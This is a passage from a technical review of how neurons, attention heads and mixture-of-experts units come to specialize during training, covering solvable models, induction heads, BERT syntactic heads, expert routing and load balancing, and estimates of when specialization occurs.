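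The team extended the theory to several hidden layers in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025; published in *Physical Review X* in 2026). Each layer has its own transition. As the amount of data grows, specialization begins in the layers nearest the input and spreads to later ones, and some neurons in a layer specialize before others. Experiments with one or two hidden layers indicate that practical algorithms can get stuck in worse solutions. Whether they do depends on the teacher, particularly on whether its outgoing weights take only a few discrete values.

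This theory describes only the best solution for each amount of data, not how training gets there. For a network with 150 inputs and 75 units, the researchers checked its predictions by starting their sampling algorithm close to the teacher. This confirms that the solution exists, but not that training from random weights would find it.

A neuron's outgoing weight affects how much data is needed to learn it. According to *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026), the feature with the largest outgoing weight in the teacher transitions first. The activation function determines whether the transition is continuous, discontinuous or absent.

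### Phases of attention heads

Catteau and colleagues asked the same question about attention heads. They used the single-location task described earlier, in which the heads must find the one informative token in a sequence. Each head has one trainable vector k, and its attention to a token depends on the inner product of k with that token. The layer averages the outputs of its heads. The number of training sequences divided by the token dimension D controls the transitions.

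In the version with a constant feature and a flipping one, the three states described earlier (symmetric, different but unspecialized, and specialized) are separate phases. Catteau and colleagues distinguish the first two by the distance between the heads, ½‖k₁ − k₂‖²/D.

With enough weight decay, the heads go directly from the symmetric to the specialized phase as the data set grows. The transition is continuous. The heads' overlaps with the flipping feature split gradually from zero, and the test error has a kink at the threshold.

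With weak weight decay, an intermediate phase appears, and the heads need more data to specialize than with somewhat stronger weight decay. Catteau and colleagues compare this phase to the memorization state of committee machines.

The theory was tested by training the layer with token dimensions of 2,000 to 6,000, using ten runs per setting, each with its own data and random initial weights. Training reached the predicted best solutions. This model therefore showed no sign of the gap found in committee machines, where algorithms need more data than is enough in principle.

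The theory is still not a proof, because it uses the replica method and assumes replica symmetry. Mathematicians have justified that assumption for convex losses, which have no separate local minima, but only under special conditions for losses like this one. Catteau and colleagues point out that the assumption needs particular scrutiny when weight decay is weak, which is when the intermediate phase occurs.

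### Strong features first

Several features can produce several transitions. In a second version of the task, the strength of each feature varies randomly between sequences, with mean zero and variance ν, and the layer has two heads for every feature. With little data, the heads learn none of the features, and adding data at first increases the test error because the heads fit noise. With more data, they learn the feature with the largest variance, and then those with smaller variances at separate thresholds. If two features have the same variance, their thresholds coincide.

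Catteau and colleagues also calculated how much data an ideal method would need. It can begin to detect a feature once

number of sequences / D > 1/ν².

For features with ν = 5 and ν = 4, these thresholds are 0.04 and 0.0625, or 160 and 250 sequences when D = 4,000. The attention layer needs more sequences in both cases, so its thresholds depend on the model and training objective as well as on the information in the data.

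Networks often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and researchers usually attribute this order to the course of training. In this model, the same order appears in the best solutions as the data set grows, regardless of how training finds them.

The researchers found a similar sequence in a more realistic transformer task, predicting the next token of an artificial language. The prediction depends on three groups of earlier positions of differing importance. Fully trained networks used more of these groups when the data set was larger.

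### Syntactic heads in BERT

To test the idea on real text, Catteau and colleagues trained a small version of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. It had four layers with eight heads each. Earlier work had shown that some heads in such models learn to link grammatically related words, such as a noun and its article.

The data sets contained between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens from books and Wikipedia. For each size, the researchers trained five models with different seeds. They hid the same words throughout training so that longer training would not provide new examples. Every run lasted 10,000 steps and processed about 2.56 million sequences, counting repeats, so a model saw each sequence about 2,560 times with the smallest data set and 43 times with the largest. The researchers evaluated each model at the point in training where its loss on separate text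 was lowest.

Syntactic specialization was measured on 1,000 newspaper sentences with grammatical annotations. An attention head is correct on a word if the other word with the strongest attention link is its grammatical parent, the word it depends on. The score is the fraction of words for which the best single head is correct. It stayed low for small data sets and rose sharply over a limited range of sizes, together with an abrupt improvement in the loss.

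This resembles the transition in the solvable model, with two important differences. First, the score comes from one head, so it shows that a syntactic head has appeared but not that the heads have divided up the work. Second, the four most common grammatical relations all emerged at about the same data set size, whereas the model predicts separate thresholds for features of different strength. The researchers suggest that other relations might have different thresholds.

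The threshold in BERT also depends partly on the training procedure. Syntactic heads appeared at every learning rate tested, from half to four times the original, but the critical data set size varied with the learning rate because training was stopped early instead of continuing to the best solution for each data set.

No experiment of this kind can prove a true phase transition, because in a finite network even a sharp rise is a smooth curve when viewed closely enough. The evidence would be stronger if the rise became steeper as models grew. Catteau and colleagues propose repeating the experiment at several model sizes, with explicit regularization and training to convergence. They also noticed that the five seeds differed most near the data set size at which syntactic heads emerged. Small disturbances have unusually large effects near a continuous transition, so this variation might help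 to locate one.

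## How do attention heads come to do different jobs?

Attention heads do not specialize immediately, even with unlimited data. Sagitova and colleagues tracked attention heads throughout training on a task that requires retrieving one informative token. They drew new sequences at every step, so a shortage of data did not affect how the heads behaved.

### Retrieving one informative token

In the general form of this task, the informative token's signal can combine any number F of features,

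θ₁k₁* + θ₂k₂* + … + θ_F k_F*.

The directions k* are the same in every sequence, but the strengths θ can change from one sequence to the next.

As before, each head scores the tokens with one trainable vector, and the layer averages the outputs of all heads. Nothing else is trainable, so the heads can reduce the error only by changing where they attend.

If the token dimension D is large, the loss depends on the overlap of each head with each feature and on numbers describing the parts of the head vectors that are perpendicular to all features. These perpendicular parts respond only to noise, and in simulations training shrinks them towards zero.

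### Together, then apart

The heads first move together towards the average signal, in a time that does not depend on D. At the end of this stage, their overlaps still differ by only about 1/√D. They then separate along the directions in which the signal varies, which takes a time that grows with the logarithm of D.

One simulation used D = 10,000, ten tokens per sequence and two heads. The signal had a constant feature and an equally strong one whose sign flipped at random. Both heads began to learn the constant feature around time 1 (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate). They stayed almost equal until around time 10, when one head turned towards the positive side of the flipping feature and the other towards the negative side. If every feature averages to zero, the heads do not first move together, and their overlaps with the features stay near zero until they separate.

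The shape of the loss explains the separation. Let a and b be the overlaps of two heads with a feature whose strength has mean zero and variance ν. While both are small, they change the loss by about

A(a + b)² − Bν(a² + b²),

where A and B are positive. The first term is a penalty for moving in the same direction. If the heads move by equal amounts in opposite directions, the penalty vanishes and the loss falls. It falls faster for a larger ν, so the heads separate along the most variable feature first and then along the others in turn. Features with equal variance split the heads at the same time.

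Sagitova and colleagues derived this formula for the start of the separation, assuming that the average signal and the initial weights are small. For the later splits, they relied on heuristic arguments and numerical solutions.

### Mixtures of features

Once the heads have split along one feature, the next feature splits them again. With four heads and two features, the overlaps end up with these signs:

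| Head | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + |
| 2 | + | − |
| 3 | − | + |
| 4 | − | − |

Each head has learned a mixture of both features. The analysis predicts this pattern because each new split tends to be perpendicular to the earlier ones (the products of the two signs in each row add up to zero). With three features, eight heads learned all eight combinations. These heads are specialized, but none is dedicated to a single feature.

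Softmax also has a cost in this task. Because a head's attention always adds up to 1, a head that points the wrong way still has to attend to something, and what it adds is noise. Sagitova and colleagues therefore designed an alternative called Bayes-softmax, in which all heads share one total. Leaving out a trainable constant for each head, the layer's attention to a token is

(sum over heads of exp(score for this token)) / (sum over heads and tokens of exp(score)).

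Suppose two heads have learned opposite signs of one feature, and a sequence has five tokens. The informative token gets a score of s from one head and −s from the other, and every noise token gets 0. The layer's attention to the informative token is then:

| s | Softmax | Bayes-softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

With softmax, this attention cannot exceed one half however large s becomes, because the misaligned head places its share on noise. The researchers proved that a softmax layer's error cannot approach zero in this task if signals and their exact opposites both occur often enough.

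Bayes-softmax heads tended to learn a single feature each, with one sign. Heads in another variant, softmax-1, can also lower their own total attention, but they still learned mixtures, so this ability alone does not explain the result. Competition between heads probably matters too, because in Bayes-softmax a head with a high score takes attention away from the others. The difference also appeared on a task built from images of handwritten digits, where softmax heads blended several digits and Bayes-softmax heads showed distinct ones.

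Heads can switch sides after the first split. In simulations with eight softmax heads, the random start could send too many heads to one side of a feature. A misplaced head later crossed to the other side, which evened out the split and lowered the loss. Sagitova and colleagues call this crossing an excursion. They could not fully describe the late movements, because these depend on the details of the initial weights.

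### One head per direction

In two other solvable models, each head ends up with a single job. Both involve in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that receives pairs of x and y = w·x, then has to predict y for one more x. Each sequence used a new vector w, so the model could not store it in its weights.

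They removed the softmax function and gave each head one key vector, one query vector and one value weight v. The head's contribution is the product of all three. From small initial weights, the heads grow one at a time, and the value weight of the growing head follows

v′ = λ²v² − cv⁵.

Here λ is the variance of the inputs along the direction the head is learning, and c is a positive number that also depends on λ. The first term is the quadratic rich-get-richer law, and the second stops the growth. The time a head takes to learn a direction is proportional to 1/λ², so a direction with half the variance takes four times as long.

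In a simulation with four heads, the inputs had variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along four perpendicular directions. The loss fell in four steps, and at each step one head aligned with the next direction. The heads that had not yet aligned stayed near zero.

Whether attention heads learn different jobs depends on how the attention layer is parameterized. Many theoretical studies merge the key and query matrices into one. The merged layer can compute the same functions, but it trains like a two-layer linear network with one output. When its initial weights are small, all its heads learn the same thing in different amounts, and the loss drops only once.

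A head with several key–query pairs can also learn several directions. Once its value weight has grown, its remaining pairs grow faster. With eight directions and four pairs per head, the loss had only two long plateaus, one for each new head. When Zhang and colleagues restored softmax, the loss still dropped once in the version with merged keys and queries, and several times in the version with separate keys and queries and one pair per head.

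### One head per task

In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) studied a softmax attention layer that solves several regression tasks at once. Each task has its own output and its own part of the input. For each task, a head has an output strength μ and an attention strength ω, which determines how much that task's part of the input guides the head's attention.

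The loss falls slowly during a warm-up phase. Let μ* and ω* belong to the head with the largest output strength for some task, and μ and ω to any other head. Then

- ln(μ*/μ) grows at a rate proportional to ω* − ω
- ln(ω*/ω) grows at a rate proportional to μ* − μ.

When one head's output is stronger than the others', its attention also becomes stronger than theirs, which widens the gap in output strength. The heads also interfere with one another, but early in training the interference is about the same for all of them, so it cancels out of the ratios between their strengths. The loss then drops suddenly as one head takes over the task.

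All heads start with equal attention strengths, so their initial output strengths determine which head wins each task. Chen and colleagues proved that the head that starts ahead on a task stays ahead throughout training. Their theorem requires at least as many heads as tasks, a clear initial leader for each task, and initial weights that already line up with the directions of the tasks. The last condition is strong because an ordinary network has to learn those directions while its heads compete.

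### Spare heads

In all three models, the loss can stay nearly level for a long time before a head takes on a new job. The models differ in what happens to the leftover heads.

| Model | What a head learns | What happens to spare heads |
|---|---|---|
| Token retrieval with softmax | a mixture of features | they add noise |
| Regression with linear attention (one separate key and query per head) | one input direction | they stay near zero |
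| Several regression tasks with softmax | one task | their output strengths shrink to almost zero |

In the two regression models, each head has a trainable output weight, so training can switch off a head that does nothing useful. The retrieval model averages all heads equally, so training cannot switch heads off this way. When Sagitova and colleagues gave each of its heads a trainable output weight, only part of the noise went away. The weight is the same for every sequence, but a head that points the wrong way in one sequence may be the right one in the next. This problem does not arise in regression, where a head that has learned a direction or task is useful in every sequence. The harm from spare heads therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture.

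It can also be hard to tell whether a head has a job at all. Researchers often notice heads that put nearly all their attention on one token, but training can produce this pattern even when the task does not require it. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied a single softmax whose scores and value vectors are both trainable. At first, all positions receive equal attention. The position whose value vector best fits the target then gains attention, which makes its value vector learn faster. For a simple classification loss, they proved that the initial ranking of the positions never changes and that all attention ends up on the top-ranked position, although many evenly spread patterns would also fit the target.

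This mechanism does not prevent heads that initially favor the same position from all converging on it, so they could duplicate one another. The theorem covers only one head, so it does not show how often this happens.

### Following heads in a small language model

Nobody knows the right features of a real language model in advance, so researchers cannot track overlaps with them. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) instead tracked how tightly the loss constrains each head. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on ordinary text and code.

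Their measure uses the volume V(t) of weight settings near the current ones whose loss differs from the current loss by less than t. The local learning coefficient is

−log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)]

for very small t. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², then V(t) is the area of a disc. Halving t halves the area, so the coefficient is 1. If the loss is only w₁² and w₂ has no effect, halving t shrinks V(t) by a factor of √2, so the coefficient is ½. A higher value means that the weights must meet more exact conditions. To measure one head, the researchers vary its weights and hold all others fixed.

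The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. Grouping the curves automatically produced groups that matched the types Wang and colleagues had assigned from the heads' behaviour, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. Most other heads had memorized common token combinations, which the researchers call multigrams. In the second layer, coefficients were higher for heads that had memorized more multigrams and lower for heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction.

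Two heads of the same type can differ. The model had two induction heads with nearly identical coefficients at the end of training, but when the researchers measured the coefficients on code alone, one was clearly higher. Switching off that head mainly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it had partly specialized in code.

The absolute values are less trustworthy than these comparisons. The method for estimating the coefficient assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues expect the estimates to rank heads correctly but cannot guarantee their accuracy.

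### Heads that change jobs

Some heads in this model changed jobs. At step 8,500, heads that later became previous-token or induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams. One first-layer head remained a multigram head throughout but handled different multigrams at step 8,500 than at step 50,000. By the end, switching it off made the model worse at predicting closing brackets, which a head in the second layer also specialised in.

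To test whether the two layers had begun to work together, Wang and colleagues disrupted only the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to the bracket head. Late in training, this made predictions of nested brackets worse. The first-layer heads seem to have given up some simple multigrams and begun to supply information to the second layer. Unlike an excursion in the retrieval model, which corrects an uneven split within one layer, this change happened as heads in another layer began to use the first-layer heads' output.

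### Several induction heads for one job

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) asked why a network develops several induction heads when one might be enough. Each of their sequences showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the network had to give. Labels were reassigned at random in every sequence, so the network could not memorize them.

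A transformer with two attention layers first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour, and head 3 showed it first and most strongly.

| Active heads in the second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
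| Head 3 only | about 98% |
| All except head 3 | about 98% |

The heads add their contributions to the same answer, so the weaker ones can together replace the strongest. Switching off any other single head had almost no effect. Someone who only switched heads off one at a time could wrongly conclude that most of them do nothing.

Singh and colleagues then trained the network from the same initial weights with only one second-layer head active. Every head could learn the task alone, but the abrupt improvement came later than it did with all eight active. The extra heads therefore speed up learning even though the finished network hardly needs them.

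Head 3 also learned fastest when trained alone, which fits the idea of a race that the head with the best start wins. The order of the other heads fits less well. Head 1 came second in the full network but was among the slowest when trained alone. The researchers suspect that head 3's presence helped it.

The first layer also had spare heads. Three of them were previous-token heads, and each could by itself raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Several previous-token heads connect to several induction heads, so an induction head does not depend on one particular previous-token head.

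### Three parts that need one another

An induction circuit has three parts. A first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies it forward, a second-layer head matches the current token to that copy, and the same second-layer head copies the right label to the output. Singh and colleagues tested how learning each part depends on the others by fixing some parts in their finished form from the start of training. They used a network whose only second-layer head was head 3.

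The abrupt improvement came after about 200,000 training steps when nothing was fixed, and after about 75,000 when the whole first-layer computation was supplied. Supplying only the correct first-layer attention pattern made little difference, so finding the previous token is not the main obstacle. Learning to copy labels was smooth, with no plateau, when the first layer and the matching step were both supplied. Learning to match also became much smoother when the first layer and the copying step were supplied.

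The researchers explain the plateau with a simple model in which the output depends on the product of three quantities. None of the three can grow quickly until the others have grown, as in a three-layer network with small initial weights.

In the same experiments, the researchers made the task harder in two ways, and both delayed the formation of induction heads in the full network. Adding character classes made matching slower to learn but not copying, while adding possible labels made copying much slower to learn but not matching.

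## How do the experts in a mixture-of-experts model divide the work?

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, the units are small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many experts while running only a few at a time. Routing also means that different experts receive different inputs, unlike the neurons and attention heads in a layer, which all receive the same inputs.

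The router has one weight vector per expert, and an expert's score is the inner product of its router vector with the token's vector. The experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax of the scores. Swapping two experts leaves the output unchanged, but only if their router vectors are swapped too. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the routing's only other symmetry is adding the same amount to every expert's score.

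### The feedback loop

Only the chosen experts learn from a token, so the router's choices affect what each expert becomes. The experts' performance in turn affects the router. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, studied a simple case in which the router picks one expert per input and the correct answer y is +1 or −1. The layer outputs π · f, where f is the expert's output and π is its softmax weight. For their loss function, gradient descent changes the expert's score on that input in proportion to

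y · f · π(1 − π).

This is positive if the expert's answer has the right sign and negative otherwise. Because the router is linear, the change also affects the expert's score on similar inputs. An expert that is slightly better on some kind of input therefore receives more of those inputs, improves by training on them, and then receives still more.

If one expert starts out better at computer code and another at prose, the loop leads to a useful division of labour. If one expert starts out better at everything, it takes most of the tokens and the others hardly train, which is called expert collapse.

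### Keeping the load even

The usual protection against collapse is a load-balancing loss, which engineers add to the main loss. *Switch Transformers* (2021) introduced its common form,

E · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_E P_E),

where E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts:

- Balanced load (every f and P is 0.25): 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1
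- Collapse (expert 1 receives every token with an average probability of 0.7, and the others have 0.1 each): 4 × (1 × 0.7 + 3 × 0 × 0.1) = 2.8

The shares fᵢ are calculated from counts, so they have no useful gradient, and training can lower this loss only by changing the probabilities Pᵢ. The slope with respect to Pᵢ is E · fᵢ, which is 4 for the overloaded expert and 0 for the others, so the router learns to give the overloaded expert a lower probability.

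*ST-MoE* (2022) multiplies the load-balancing loss by 0.01 so that it does not overwhelm the main objective. A larger multiplier makes the load more even, but *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that the balancing gradients can then hinder specialization.

A newer method, from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), balances the load without any extra gradient. It adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After each batch, the bias goes down a little for experts that received too many tokens and up for those that received too few. Suppose two experts have scores of 0.50 and 0.48 for a token. After 30 downward steps of 0.001, the first expert's score counts as 0.47, so the token goes to the second.

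Biases do not always balance the load better than a balancing loss. *MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) compared the two methods in small language models. On average, the busiest expert in a layer received 28% more tokens than an even share with the balancing loss and 52% more with biases. The models' final losses on new text were about the same.

### Equal load is not specialization

A router that assigned tokens to experts at random would spread the load evenly, but every expert would see the same mixture of tokens, so nothing would lead them to specialize. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) concludes that a router with a balancing loss still behaved as if it were choosing at random, even though the load was even to within 0.4%.

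Specialization can also occur with an uneven load. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, eight experts classified data from four clusters. Four experts each received one cluster, the other four received no data, and accuracy was 100%. If the router gives its chosen expert a probability of 1, this solution has a balancing loss of 8 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 2, twice the value for an even load.

*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) therefore measures the two properties separately. It trains models on a mixture of clearly distinct domains and compares the learned router with a reference router that assigns tokens by domain. The reference router outperformed every learned routing method tested.

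How much experts specialize also depends on the batch over which the load is balanced. If a small batch contains only code, balancing the load within it spreads the code over all experts, so no expert can specialize in code. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) analyses a simplified version in which each token's vector is μ + ξ, where μ is common to the whole batch and ξ differs between tokens. It proves that a router with an almost even load must give every expert nearly the same score for μ, so what the tokens have in common cannot affect which experts they reach. This might explain an earlier finding that experts lost their specialization when engineers balanced the load over small batches.

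### When experts find the clusters in the data

Chen and colleagues proved that experts can divide up clustered data. In their task, each input contains a marker for its cluster, a feature whose sign gives the correct answer, and another cluster's feature with a random sign. When the two features are equally strong, a single network of the same type as their experts gets at most 87.5% of answers right, because it cannot distinguish the feature that gives the answer from the random one. An expert that handles only one cluster can ignore the other clusters' features.

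The router's weights start at zero, and random noise spreads the inputs almost evenly over the experts. Each expert learns the cluster whose feature best matches the initial weights of one of its neurons. The neurons cube their weighted sums, so a closer match grows faster, and a small initial advantage becomes a large one. The router then learns the markers that identify each cluster and sends each input to an expert that has learned its cluster.

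If the initial weights alone decide which experts handle which clusters, some clusters may have no expert. With four clusters, the chance that every cluster gets at least one expert is 9% for four experts, 62% for eight and 96% for sixteen. The theorem therefore requires more experts than clusters. But in the experiments, eight experts averaged 99.5% accuracy on four clusters over ten runs, which suggests that later training can assign experts to clusters that started without one.

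Linear experts reached only 93.0% in the same test, although a mixture of linear experts could in principle solve the task. Their router never separated the clusters well.

Chen and colleagues normalized the experts' gradients, so each expert takes equally large steps however few inputs it receives. This keeps experts that receive more inputs from training faster and removes much of the feedback loop, so the theorem does not show that ordinary training avoids collapse.

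Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, studied a harder task in which the outputs are continuous. Each cluster has its own function, and all clusters share another function, g, whose strengths across the clusters add up to zero. For example, the target might include +g in one cluster and −g in another. The researchers constructed a case in which a single network never finds the direction that g depends on, because the clusters' contributions to the network's gradient cancel.

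An MoE can learn both parts, but the router has no useful differences to learn from until each expert partly aligns with one cluster's function. This alignment takes roughly d^(k−1) examples, where d is the number of inputs and k is the lowest order of polynomial in the target functions. With d = 200 and k = 4, that is about eight million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The router then needs only about d examples to separate the clusters. After that, g no longer cancels, and the experts can learn it.

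Kawata and colleagues trained the experts and the router in turn and gave the experts new random weights halfway through. In ordinary training, the experts and the router learn at the same time, so the experts can adapt to the router's early mistakes.

### Experts that start as copies

Engineers sometimes build an MoE from an ordinary trained model, a method called upcycling. They copy a layer's feedforward network once for each expert and add a new router. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) found that upcycling improved language and image models with about half the compute of the original training.

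The experts start out identical but, unlike identical neurons, they diverge during training. The new router has random weights and sends them different tokens, so they receive different gradients. At first, the router has little to learn from. If the weights of the chosen experts add up to 1, identical experts give the same output whichever ones the router picks, so the main loss gives the router no gradient. As in Kawata and colleagues' analysis, the experts have to become different before the router can learn which one suits which token.

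Evidence on how long this takes is indirect. *OLMoE* (2024) describes a test of upcycling in which researchers turned a model trained on 2 trillion tokens into an MoE with eight experts and trained it on another 610 billion. After comparing it with an MoE trained from scratch, they decided not to use upcycling for their own model. One reason they suggest is that the copied weights already suit an ordinary model so well that they leave little room for exploration. Wang and colleagues suggest that upcycling may explain why the experts in the open model Mixtral show little specialization, but they did not test this.

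Another option is to train each copy on a different data set before combining them. A later paper, *Sparse Upcycling* (2024), cites evidence that this method's advantage over plain copying shrinks with longer training. Plain copies may therefore eventually perform as well, though that would not prove that their experts had specialized as much.

*Drop-Upcycling* (2025) makes the copies different from the start. For each expert, it selects a fraction r of the hidden neurons and replaces all their weights with random ones of similar size. The remaining neurons keep their trained weights. If the selection is independent for each expert, two experts share a fraction (1 − r)² of their neurons, or 25% for r = 0.5. The experts give different outputs immediately, so the router can start learning from the main loss, but the model loses some of its trained weights.

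### What experts specialize in

How specialized the experts in trained language models appear depends on what researchers measure. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find which interpretable features each of 128 experts dominated. In the three layers examined, most pairs of experts shared almost no features. On average, 46% to 59% of an expert's features belonged to that expert alone.

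*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that, for each domain of text, 13% to 23% of the experts contained 66% to 83% of the neurons specific to that domain. The router tended to send a domain's tokens to these experts, but the correlation was moderate.

Many experts have roles narrower than a subject area. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes a loose progression through the layers, in which early experts join parts of words, middle ones handle syntax, later ones retrieve knowledge about particular domains, and the last ones enforce formatting.

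Models also differ in how they divide languages among experts. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly routers weighted each expert on Hebrew and on English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts showed a preference for one language, while about a quarter did in a Nemotron model.

Wang and colleagues argue that routing often does not follow topics in the way people would expect. Tokens with similar internal vectors must receive similar routing scores, but the vectors reflect more than the topic. The researchers ran solutions to mathematics problems through three MoE models. Two solutions to the same problem written by different language models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems written by the same language model.

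In the last layers of another model, gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts. The active experts diverged only as the model wrote its answer, so a study of prompts alone can miss specialization.

Routing can also make experts seem more different than they are. *Beyond Routing* (2026) tested image models and found that every expert could distinguish living things from inanimate objects. An expert may therefore be able to do work that the router usually gives to others.

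### Does the same division come back?

Expert 5 in one run need not correspond to expert 5 in another, so researchers have to match experts before comparing runs. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM* for an image model that learns from three larger "teacher" models. In each run, different groups of its 15 experts served different teachers. After matching, a similar division appeared for every random seed, though less clearly in the deepest layer.

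This evidence is weaker than it seems. The router's input included which teacher was in use, which encourages a division by teacher. Matching also picks the most similar pairs, so it makes any two runs look more alike. The comparison was visual and did not measure how much agreement chance would produce.

Tran and colleagues also matched the experts of two independently trained models. They could then average the models' weights in any proportion with little increase in loss. This suggests the runs had found similar solutions, but it does not show what any expert does.

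Individual routing decisions are much less stable. Xin trained small language models with 16 experts per layer, four of them active for each token. Changing one initial weight by the smallest possible amount, with the same seed and data, changed 93% of the final routing decisions. Splitting the computation differently among processors, which affects only rounding errors, changed 92%. Neither change had much effect on the models' losses.

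The divergence began when two experts had almost the same score for a token, because a rounding error can then change which one receives it. This changes the gradients of both experts, and the difference spreads. An ordinary model with a similar number of active parameters was far more stable at the same numerical precision.

The 92% figure overstates how much the division of labour changed, because a decision counts as different even if three of the four experts are the same. There are 1,820 ways to choose four experts out of 16, so two unrelated routers with even loads would pick the same four experts in about 0.05% of decisions, compared with 8% in these runs. Xin also did not match experts between runs, so some of the changes could come from experts swapping roles.

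Switching to a different processor layout after 10% of training changed about 60% of the final decisions, while switching after 84% changed only 15%.

### Branches that divide features consistently

Some image networks have parallel branches, which are groups of neurons that exchange no information for several layers. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) studied how these branches divide features among themselves. These networks have no router, and every branch receives every image.

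The best-known example is AlexNet, an image network from 2012 whose designers split its first layers into two branches to fit them on two graphics processors. One branch learned mostly black-and-white edge detectors and the other mostly colour detectors. The same division between edges and colour appeared when researchers retrained AlexNet, used other architectures with two early branches, or trained on a different collection of photographs. Because the branches are interchangeable, either one can become the colour branch.

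Later layers can also specialize. In one layer of another network, InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related features were in a branch with only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 10²⁰. However, this branch also used larger filters than its neighbours, which may have made it better suited to curves. Filter size cannot be the whole explanation, because the corresponding branch in the previous layer specialized in colour.

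Voss and colleagues suggest that there is a feedback loop between the layers of a branch. If the first layer detects colours, the next layer can most easily build colour features, and those features make further colour detectors in the first layer more useful.

The researchers also propose that the same split may keep coming back because branches separate groups that would form anyway. In networks without early branches, colour detectors and black-and-white detectors tend to connect to different neurons in the next layer. The second-strongest pattern in these connections was spatial frequency, or how fine the detected detail is. When the researchers trained a network with four branches, the branches differed in frequency as well as colour.

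## Can the moment of specialization be predicted?

Researchers can use the task and training settings alone to forecast roughly when attention heads will specialize in a solvable model and when induction heads will appear in a language model. These forecasts give a typical time, and individual seeds deviate from it. An early warning, by contrast, is a quantity that is measured during a run and changes before the model's behaviour does.

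### A formula for attention heads

In the token-retrieval task of Sagitova and colleagues, the heads leave the unspecialized state by the same kind of exponential escape as the units of the soft committee machine. Let D be the token dimension and η the scale of the initial weights, so that a head's initial overlap with any feature is about η/√D. If the separation grows at rate C, it becomes visible after a time of about

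(1/C) · ln(√D/η).

The rate C is the steepest downward curvature of the loss at the unspecialized state.

Sagitova and colleagues turned this into a precise conjecture. They define the specialization time as the first moment when the overlaps of two heads differ by more than a small fixed threshold. They conjecture that, as D grows, this time divided by ln(√D/η) approaches a constant that doesn't depend on the initial weights, the data or the threshold. Their heuristic argument gives 1/C for this constant.

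They tested the conjecture with 100 runs per setting. As the initial weights shrank, the average rescaled time approached the same value for different values of D. The spread between runs also shrank, but some remained at any fixed D because C varies slightly between data sets. In a version of the task with handwritten digits, each digit had its own characteristic time.

Catteau and colleagues showed that the same curvature also determines how much data the heads need. For features that average to zero, they found that

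- specialization time / ln(√D/η) approaches 1/C when D is large and η is small
- α/λ approaches 1/C when weight decay is strong.

Here α is the critical number of training sequences divided by D. The data push the heads apart with strength αC, and weight decay pulls them back with strength λ. The heads specialize when the push is stronger, which happens once α exceeds λ/C.

In this model, one can calculate C before training. For small initial weights, L tokens per sequence, H softmax heads and a strongest feature of variance ν, the curvature works out to

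C = ν(L − 1)(L − 2) / (HL³).

With ν = 5, L = 5 and H = 4, C is 0.12. If D = 4,000 and η = 0.01, the heads should specialize at about time 73, in the units of the equations. With λ = 10, they should need about 83 sequences per dimension. A feature with twice the variance would halve both numbers.

The equality holds only for the first feature the heads learn, and only in these limits. Catteau and colleagues used much weaker weight decay in their experiments, with λ at 0.2 or less. The formula also requires the variance of the strongest feature, which nobody knows in advance for a real language model.

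### How much seeds differ in timing

The conjecture says that the differences between seeds become negligible in the limit, but the limit is a long way off. A worked estimate for two heads and one feature shows how far. Suppose the separation between the heads starts at ηz/√D, where z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. It reaches a fixed small size ε at time

t = (1/C) · [ln(√D/η) + ln ε − ln|z|].

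Only the last term depends on the seed. The standard deviation of ln|z| is π/√8, or about 1.11, so the specialization time has a standard deviation of about 1.11/C. The table compares this with the leading term, ln(√D/η)/C.

| D | η | ln(√D/η) | Standard deviation as a share of the leading term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 9.2 | 12% |

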